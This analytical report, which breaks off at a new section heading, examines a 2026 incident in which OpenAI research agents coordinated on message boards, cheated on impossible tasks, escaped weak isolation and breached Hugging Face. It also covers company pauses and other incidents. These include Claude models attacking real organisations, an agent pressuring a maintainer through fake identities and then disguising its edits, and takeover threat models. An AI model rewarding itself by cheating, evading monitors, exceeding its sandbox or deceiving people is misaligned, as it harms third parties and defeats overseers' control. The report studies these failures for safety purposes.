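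A threshold could still have helped if OpenAI had counted evidence from outside its formal tests. By 6 July, the company knew that its agents had found a previously unknown flaw in a real product and used it to take control of an internal system. That was a good reason to review the model's level before resuming hacking tests the next day, even though one flaw in one product doesn't put a model at the Critical level.

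Training had also rewarded the agents for cheating. In one case described in OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. The model was also trained while the first message board and the accidental internet access were available, so it may have learned some of July's behaviour through a leak that OpenAI failed to close in May. None of OpenAI's High or Critical thresholds would have caught this change in propensity, because they measure capability.

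Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators think that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. That is more than the 22% that no model has solved, possibly because models solved some of the impossible ones by other routes. Capability thresholds don't measure whether a test is badly designed. Removing the impossible tasks would help, but customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

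The agents had no direct internet access, but their isolation was weak. They all shared a software store that could reach the internet, which gave them a way out. A capability threshold wouldn't have revealed this fault. It could have prevented the incident only if the framework had required containment to be tested before hacking tests began, which it did not.

Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read some models' written reasoning, but mainly when employees were using the models to write code, and less often in research. Capability scores would not have shown that nobody was monitoring the agents. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim with hindsight and nobody outside the company has tested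 it.

Finally, people made poor decisions about the alerts they did receive. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents were still unaware of its existence or significance on 5 and 6 July. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, because later runs would have used the same store. But it would probably have prompted a closer look at why the agents were communicating.

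A capability threshold wouldn't have corrected this either, but a rule about incidents might have. OpenAI has now adopted one, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### Had the research model already reached Critical?

In July, Platformer and other outsiders argued that the research model seemed to meet OpenAI's Critical criteria. OpenAI didn't answer Platformer's question about this, but it had told Fortune that it would publish a technical report after a thorough review. The report came out a month later and doesn't address the question.

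According to OpenAI, the incident showed that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This is relevant to the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Nobody gave the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI says they found new flaws, built ways to exploit them and moved through the company's systems without human direction.

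There are three reasonable objections. The framework describes what "a model" can do, whereas this attack involved about 700 agents sharing their discoveries. The agents also started with credentials that people had leaked, which made the target easier. And the other criterion for Critical, which involves flaws of every severity in many critical systems, is much harder to meet on this evidence.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because an attacker with access to a model can also run many copies of it. The leaked credentials are a stronger objection, but they gave the agents only ordinary user access, and the agents then gained administrator control on their own. The research model probably met the novel-attack criterion, or came close enough that OpenAI should have published its reasons for deciding otherwise.

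A Critical designation would have made little difference to the research model, since OpenAI stopped training and running it on 25 July, but it would have mattered more for other models of similar ability. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, with extra training in persistence and in working with other agents. So a company might train a model past a dangerous level of capability without making it larger.

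### The safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe, which is a weaker claim than saying they would have prevented it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. That reviewer can also block actions. Wijk and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's safeguards, but they thought the company's filters for hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

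But these safeguards weren't running. OpenAI had switched off the hacking filters to measure the models' full ability, and the filters would have flagged the ExploitGym test itself. The claim is therefore some reassurance about ordinary customers' use of the products, but very little about the next test of a more capable model.

OpenAI could, however, have measured the model's full hacking skill while using a monitor to stop it if it left the test environment. Such a monitor wouldn't have reduced the model's ability to solve the task inside. The company now plans to monitor models' reasoning whenever they have access to tools.

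The same kind of safeguard hindered the victim's investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines instead.

### How close did this come to a takeover?

Cotra claims that the incident was more than half of the way to an AI takeover. As Platformer quotes her, she is comparing the agents' behaviour with what a takeover would require in four respects: how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their unwanted goals are, and how deceptive they are. Her claim does not mean that a takeover had a 50% chance of happening. She argues that another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company.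 They could then recruit newer models, try to make those models loyal to the group, and weaken the company's security. She expects frontier agents to be capable of starting such an operation within six months.

OpenAI takes a much calmer view of the behaviour, calling the incident "an outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Its own chronology makes this hard to accept, because although the full attack may have been rare, several of its elements were not. Message boards first appeared in May, during ordinary training tasks, and came back within days of the July repair. The outside investigators also found that another group of agents had started a separate board about five hours before the main one.

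A better reply to Cotra is that the agents' goals stayed narrow. They were trying to pass a test, and there is no good evidence that their goals included power for its own sake or survival beyond their runs. Some deliberately risked their own runs to get information for the others. A takeover would also require hiding from people for a long time, which these agents barely attempted. "Halfway" overstates the danger if the remaining steps are much harder than those already taken.

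The agents' cooperation was also less impressive than it looks from the numbers. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, which partly explains the "culture of emergent cooperation" that alarmed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The cooperation often went badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when none replied. Others crashed their own runs or acted on confident predictions that proved wrong. Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI analysts may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were.

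The attack of 19 July is the best evidence for Cotra's side. Agents running on a different model regained administrator control with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Nobody has shown that the earlier agents planned this, but their work could outlast them without a plan. Reuters also reported, according to Platformer, that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting free of OpenAI's constraints. Reuters couldn't establish whether that case was connected to the break-in. An independent investigation of 13 to 19 July would do more to settle the dispute than any argument about percentages, because it could show whether the agents were trying to keep their foothold inside OpenAI or had it by accident.

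## What the companies paused, for how long and why

OpenAI stopped training and running its research model on 25 July. It then delayed work on other models, and so did Anthropic. Together, the two companies slowed or stopped part of their work at least ten times in 2026. Most of these slowdowns were narrower than the headlines suggested, and a capability threshold clearly played a part in only two.

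| Who and when | What stopped | Stated reason | Did an incident come first? | Was a threshold involved? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Its hacking abilities | None cited | No | Amodei dates the end to June |
| OpenAI, from late July | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | Security of the research systems | Yes | No | Work resumed one workload at a time |
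| OpenAI, two weeks in July or August | RL training on its latest models meant for release | Security and wider monitoring | Yes | Unclear | Apparently over by 18 August |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Astra might be at Critical | Yes, but without Astra | Yes | Release began on 3 September, a few weeks late |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Testing safeguards and gathering evidence of alignment | Yes | Yes | Restarted under new requirements |
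| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Better alignment and security | Yes | None reported | The RL pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Stronger containment | Yes | No new one reported | Resumed after repairs |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's unauthorised behaviour | Yes, about a week earlier | No new one reported | No release reported by the end of November |
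| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some newer models | Safeguards needed to catch up | None cited | None reported | Still in force on 30 November |
| Anthropic, November to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment | No, says Amodei | None reported | Still in force on 30 November |

These are all delays that a company chose and attributed to safety or security concerns. We exclude government orders because they show what officials feared but very little about what the company would have done by itself. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), for example, describes six months at Anthropic that began with a long warning essay and ended with "a White House shutdown". We also exclude delays over weak performance. Neither company gave that reason in these ten cases, although a company with a disappointing model would probably rather talk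 about safety.

### August: two reasons at once

On 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. The rules required isolated test environments, tighter limits on tools and network access, and monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause and said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It said it was moving safety and alignment work first, though outsiders have only its word for this. A company that only wanted to release its product would have been tempted to move that work last.

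OpenAI didn't reply when asked when the two weeks began, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The start date could show which trigger came first. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August, from test results that were only a few days old. If the pause began on 21 July, it was over by 4 August, and the Astra results can hardly have caused it. If it began on 4 August, it ran until the day of the announcement, and both triggers could have contributed. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused for two weeks after the incident to harden its training systems, which slightly favours the earlier date but doesn't settle the question.

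Accounts also differ on what stopped. OpenAI's August announcement mentions RL training on the latest models intended for release, and its September one mentions "certain frontier training". The Standard reported that the company paused its model testing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The narrower wording in OpenAI's announcements is the safest to use, because the company has also said that smaller-scale training continued during the slowdown.

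The spokesperson attributed Astra's delay of "a certain number of weeks" partly to the pause after the break-in and partly to extra time OpenAI took to make the launch safe. The break-in delayed Astra even though Astra had no part in it, which is what we'd expect if the problem lay in the systems that OpenAI's models share.

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. If risk alone had decided the order, the smaller runs would probably have gone first. They may have been last in line for secure machines, or the largest run may have mattered more to the business.

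With two triggers so close together, August can't show whether OpenAI would have slowed down for either one alone.

### September: an incident and an old threshold

The September case looks simpler. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed both on 1 October. The pause would therefore have begun on 20 September, only 23 days after the large August run restarted.

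OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. According to the statement, the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers that should have kept them apart. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a more difficult route.

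OpenAI had spent weeks hardening its systems and had restarted its biggest run under the new requirements, but agents could still get out. This counts against the idea that July exposed one local fault, which OpenAI then repaired. However, OpenAI had told these agents to escape, so their success is evidence of ability and doesn't show that they would have tried without being told to.

OpenAI's September pause may have been a response to a capability threshold as well as to the incident. No new threshold was reported in September, but an old one was already in force. Astra had been at Critical since 1 September, and OpenAI's standard for that level includes containing a model's harmful actions during development. A model getting onto the internet is a sign that containment has failed. If the research model was also at the Critical level, OpenAI's existing policy roughly required it to stop.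 It is therefore easier to tell in September than in August whether the incident or a threshold led to the pause, but still not certain.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best case in the table for a risk that capability thresholds don't measure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the shelving to 28 September and says that OpenAI's researchers had voiced safety concerns. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, so it held back a finished model at least partly because of what the model tended to do.

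The case is imperfect because an agent that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product. Few customers want software that does things they told it not to do. OpenAI could have made the same decision just to avoid complaints and lawsuits, though those complaints would also be about the agent's propensity.

### Anthropic's argument for carrying on

Axios reported that Anthropic said on 14 August that following its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By then OpenAI had restricted Astra but hadn't yet announced the RL pause. Anthropic's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a company that has already reduced the risk in other ways gains less from pausing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised OpenAI's pause on similar grounds. She argued that pacing means companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay.

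The problem is the condition that Anthropic follows its safeguards. Its models had got into outside organisations during tests because they had internet access they weren't supposed to have. Axios notes that the models did not technically escape, but that puts more of the fault on the company, since the rule existed and somebody had failed to apply it. A report can show that a set of safeguards would work, but an audit is needed to check whether staff will apply them on a busy day.

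On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The two companies' responses were therefore more alike than they had appeared. Both stopped some of their riskiest work that summer but kept developing new models.

### The delay that no incident prompted

Amodei had called for the industry to slow down in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

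In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not do so. But he thinks that developers now need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", and he proposes laws to make them slow down.

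His case for staying in the race depends on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage about the pretraining delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that he will extend the delay if progress by January doesn't satisfy the company.

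This lasted at least six weeks, longer than OpenAI's two training pauses, which totaled 25 days. It also seems better evidence of private concern, because Anthropic wasn't responding to an accident. But there are at least three reasons to discount it.

OpenAI had just lost several weeks itself, so a pause put Anthropic at less of a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic could justify one with less internal alarm.

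Some of the work also protects Anthropic's own property. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where it said the reason was to protect its model weights from theft. Stolen weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the theft would also be a commercial disaster. The public essay added alignment as a reason. Both reasons may well be true, but Anthropic could want to prevent theft without worrying about how the model behaves.

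The stage of training also matters, because agents can do harm during RL but a model in pretraining has no tools to misuse. OpenAI's pauses removed a danger that existed at the time, while Anthropic's delay allowed more time before a danger that might come later, so the lack of an incident in Anthropic's case is about what we'd expect.

Anthropic took other steps at the same time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, says the company is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and setting up new computing systems to protect its models' weights. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make later models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt from the wait.

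Amodei's critics mostly accept that these steps help. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or why he expects the company would notice and stop if it couldn't. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic can keep its promise to stop only if it recognises when it should.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post defends him with a rough calculation. If AI has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with someone else in the lead, then Anthropic stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. The conclusion follows from those numbers, but the gap between them is Anthropic's opinion of its rivals, and each rival could do the same calculation with the names swapped.

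Lifland (2026) disagrees more deeply in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international deal, and resume slowly only if China refused.

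OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, along with the shared safety thresholds described earlier. Lotz reports that these limits would change over time. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and wants every frontier developer to commit to the same. The essay gives no numerical limit, date or enforcement body. It is a weaker commitment than the 2025 promise to halt at Critical, which at least specifies what a model must be able to do before the promise applies.

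### Did releases slow down?

If these delays had much effect, it should eventually show in how often the companies release models. OpenAI's main releases in 2026 were as follows.

| Release date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|
| 5 March | |
| 23 April | 49 |
| 9 July | 77 |
| 3 September | 56 |
| None reported by 30 November | At least 88 |

OpenAI released Astra a few weeks late, by its own account, yet the gap before the 3 September release was shorter than the previous one. If the delay was three weeks, OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra after 35 days. Anyone judging only by release dates would have concluded that the company was speeding up during the most widely reported slowdown of the year.

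The open gap at the end looks more like a slowdown, but four intervals are too few to prove it. Even if nothing had changed at OpenAI, the latest of four gaps would have a one in four chance of being the longest. The first three gaps averaged about 61 days. If the gaps are normally distributed, a 95% prediction range for the next one runs up to about 133 days, so OpenAI could have released nothing until the middle of January without the gap looking unusual.

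The shelved model is better evidence of a slowdown than the series of release dates. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, which would have been 28 to 58 days after Astra and close to the company's normal pace. We know why OpenAI shelved it, so we don't need statistics to show that the company slowed down in the autumn. We can't tell yet whether the slower pace will last.

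Anthropic's releases show no obvious slowdown. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, followed 48 days later by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases seem to conflict with the pause on general releases, and Scripps News reports both without explaining how they fit together. According to Tech Trenches, the pause covers only some newer models and lasts until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse, so the company could keep updating the models it already sold. The pretraining delay couldn't have affected any of these releases. Starting a model's pretraining in January instead of November may not delay its release at all, and any delay would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

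### What the delays cost, and who can check

OpenAI gave no figure for what it lost through its August delays. Amodei says in his essay that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is right, Anthropic lost much more by holding back Mythos, which was ready to sell, than it did through the November delay.

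Lifland estimates a far smaller effect from the November delay. In his group's model of AI progress, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

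In the same model, the 14-day wait delays automation more because it applies again with each new system. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more and more of AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland's group favours a much longer slowdown. But the comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than any of the individual numbers, because it depends less on the model's predicted dates for automation.

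A delay that barely affects capabilities can still be expensive for the company, but Anthropic's share price gives no evidence that this one was. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the announcement. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that the delay was cheap.

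Anthropic's faster progress could more than make up for the delay. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the previous year's pace in the other 46 weeks of the year. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, Anthropic would make about 60 weeks' worth, still more than in the previous year. Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

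Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that nobody outside will see pretraining begin. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computing power for their later training anyway, which would make the "delay" an ordinary gap in the schedule. Someone argues in reply that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is some protection, but it works better against an outright lie than against a generous description of a normal schedule.

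The prospectus is the best evidence that Anthropic's delay was real, because a company that misleads investors in such a document faces legal penalties. Even Tech Trenches accepts on these grounds that the delay happened. No comparable document supports OpenAI's August and September pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training its most advanced models on 1 October, 22 days earlier.

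The repairs that ended the pauses are also hard to confirm. The same report says that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

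Evaluators working inside the companies could answer most of these questions by checking the planned date of a training run, looking at what the freed chips were doing and watching staff test a repair. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let them in, but thezvi reports that the companies aren't giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator would need to see the training schedule to confirm that a pause took place, and that schedule is one of the trade secrets a company would most want to keep from its rivals.

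## Other incidents of 2026 and whether they share a cause

If the danger behind the July break-in is systemic, other developers' agents should have misbehaved in similar ways and for similar reasons. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* relays an Axios report from late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them still unpublished. The number comes from unnamed sources, and the report doesn't define an incident. The dozen or so cases that companies and agencies have described are more useful, because we can ask what went wrong in each.

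### One contractor, three companies

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and then got into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

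All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking exercises for AI developers. The testers had hidden a secret on a simulated network, and the model had to break in and find it. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

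- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, which happened to share its name with a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and it got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software registry, and the code ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Early on, its reasoning noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
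- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it worked out that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic thinks the faulty set-up explains these incidents better than any fault in the models' alignment. That explanation is reasonable for the research model and mostly reasonable for Mythos 5, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but Anthropic's description of the incident doesn't mention such reasoning in the other two. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that only its newest model stopped, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

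On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case very similar to Anthropic's. One of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise, after the testers told it that it had no internet access. Again, the fictional target's name matched a real web address. It may have been the same exercise, though neither company says so. ComplexDiscovery, a news site, reports that Irregular traced an incident with a Meta model to the same fault as Anthropic's. Common Dreams lists Google among the companies that have disclosed incidents but doesn't describe Google's.

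Irregular has added little information. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the company unintentionally made internet access available in "a few interactions". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were in total.

### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different kind of accident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to break into them. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

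| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only a watchful person had prevented it.

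Cotra expects later agents to pay more attention to people than the Hugging Face attackers did, and this agent did so within about two weeks of that attack. It was still easy to catch once AISI looked, since staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had already gone on for three days.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, a gap at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time, but this calculation assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One of Sol's two actions began with a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. So although the exercise caught models from two companies, the Sol case was partly a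 result of what the other company's agent did.

AISI blames its own set-up for some of this. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The prompt also specified which networks the agents could attack but not what they could do on the internet. Yet some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say when the agents recognised that they were acting in the real world.

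### Agents that nobody had asked to hack

Several of OpenAI's cases are harder to explain with the sceptical view that all these agents did what their testers wanted, only in the wrong place.

Common Dreams reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's national healthcare database. *Profitable Panic*, a sceptical commentary from AI Central, describes a smaller incident, in which an agent accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, and adds that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government.

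Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), working for the security firm Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours reviewing the public traces for *Rogue Agents Investigation*. They confirmed that agents had reached staging sites, which are copies of a website used by its developers for testing. They couldn't rule out access to sensitive data because some of the records were gone. They think someone had asked the agents to look up public health figures and other statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation, and that the agents bypassed the limits of their test environment when they had trouble finding them. This case is more worrying than its modest damage suggests, because an agent looking up prescription statistics has no instruction to attack anything.

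OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had meddled with the websites of the US Department of Education, the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, though it said none of this was a breach. The research lab Transluce had independently found the first of these incidents.

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another group of OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at times posing as one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known months before the public did. Majid and colleagues reproduce a June message from what appears to be the same wiki, in which an agent asks for Australian health data and ways to retrieve it. The wiki and the Australian portal are therefore probably part of the same episode.

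Further disclosures followed in October, according to AI Central. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents and millions of automated requests, which it thinks may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no compromised systems. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that during an automated test in July one of its models had sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a public website. The site's spam filter caught the tip.

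### The cases side by side

| Case | Stage | Barrier that failed | Did the model know its limits? | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three victims | Testing | Isolation from the internet (set-up error) | The prompt wrongly said it had no internet | Anthropic searched its records after the July disclosure |
| OpenAI model in an Irregular test | Testing | Isolation from the internet (set-up error) | The testers wrongly said it had no internet | Irregular told OpenAI |
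| Meta model in an Irregular test | Testing | Isolation from the internet (set-up error) | Unclear | Meta announced it |
| UK exercise | Testing | No barrier to the internet, by design, and no live monitoring | Partly: it knew which networks it could attack | A general security alert at AISI |
| OpenAI agents on the Australian portal | Possibly testing | Limits on web access | Unclear | OpenAI told the government, late |
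| OpenAI agents on US government sites | Training or testing | Unclear | Unclear | Transluce found one, and OpenAI confirmed three |
| OpenAI agents on the German-language wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | It became public in September, though OpenAI apparently knew earlier |
| OpenAI agents on Wikimedia's sites | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Wikimedia disclosed it |
| OpenAI research model, 20 September | Training | Isolation from the internet (set-up error) | Unclear | OpenAI disclosed it |
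| Anthropic's false police tip | Testing | No check on what the model sent | Unclear | Anthropic found it about two months later |

The incidents whose stage is known all happened during training or testing, not public use. This is partly because developers test models with their safeguards off. The gap may also partly reflect where people looked, since a company can search the logs of its own tests much more easily than it can learn what a customer's agent did on somebody else's website.

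Too many entries in the column on limits are blank. We learn much more about a model's propensities when it breaks a rule it knows about than when it breaks one it was never told.

### Five incidents, one fault

Anthropic's three incidents and the one each at OpenAI and Meta all originated in Irregular's environment, so it would be a mistake to count them as five separate warnings or even as three independent company failures.

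Suppose each of the three companies has a 10% chance of such an incident in a given year. If the causes are separate, the chance that all three have one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which would be surprising enough to call for a deep explanation. But if they use the same contractor, and the contractor has a 10% chance of leaving internet access open, the chance that all three are exposed is 10%.

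An open connection doesn't attack anyone, however. The models also had to go through it:

P(incidents at all three) = P(fault) × P(A attacks | fault) × P(B attacks | fault) × P(C attacks | fault)

The fault appears once in this formula, however many companies it affects. The other three terms are about the models and could provide evidence of a shared tendency, but little evidence of how strong it is. If a company ran 1,000 exposed tests and its model had only a 0.5% chance of attacking something real in each, the chance of at least one incident would still be over 99%.

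The contractor, Irregular, doesn't account for all of the incidents. ComplexDiscovery notes that it had no part in the Hugging Face break-in or in an incident during a test of Kimi, a Chinese model. The Record reports that the UK case was also separate.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but most of that difference probably has little to do with the models, since Mythos 5 appears in both sets.

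Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope, including failed ones. Few if any of AISI's 19 actions would have met Anthropic's definition. The totals are also hard to compare, because all of AISI's agents had an open connection, whereas Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access" and doesn't say how many had a working route. If only 600 did, Anthropic's rate would be 1%.

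What the public sees also depends on who is looking:

reported incidents = number of runs × chance of an incident per run × chance that someone finds and reports it

If the last term rises from 5% to 50%, reports rise tenfold even though the agents haven't changed.

AI Central complains that the press covers AI incidents like plane crashes and never mentions how often AI systems work normally. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it doesn't justify AI Central's own calm. Aviation authorities can show that crashes are rare because they know roughly how many flights there are. Nobody has published the total number of agent runs, so "tens of thousands" of incidents could be a tiny fraction of them or a worrying one. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked a Senate subcommittee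 in September for more public information about such incidents. To show how common incidents are, that information would have to include the uneventful runs.

### Which explanation fits

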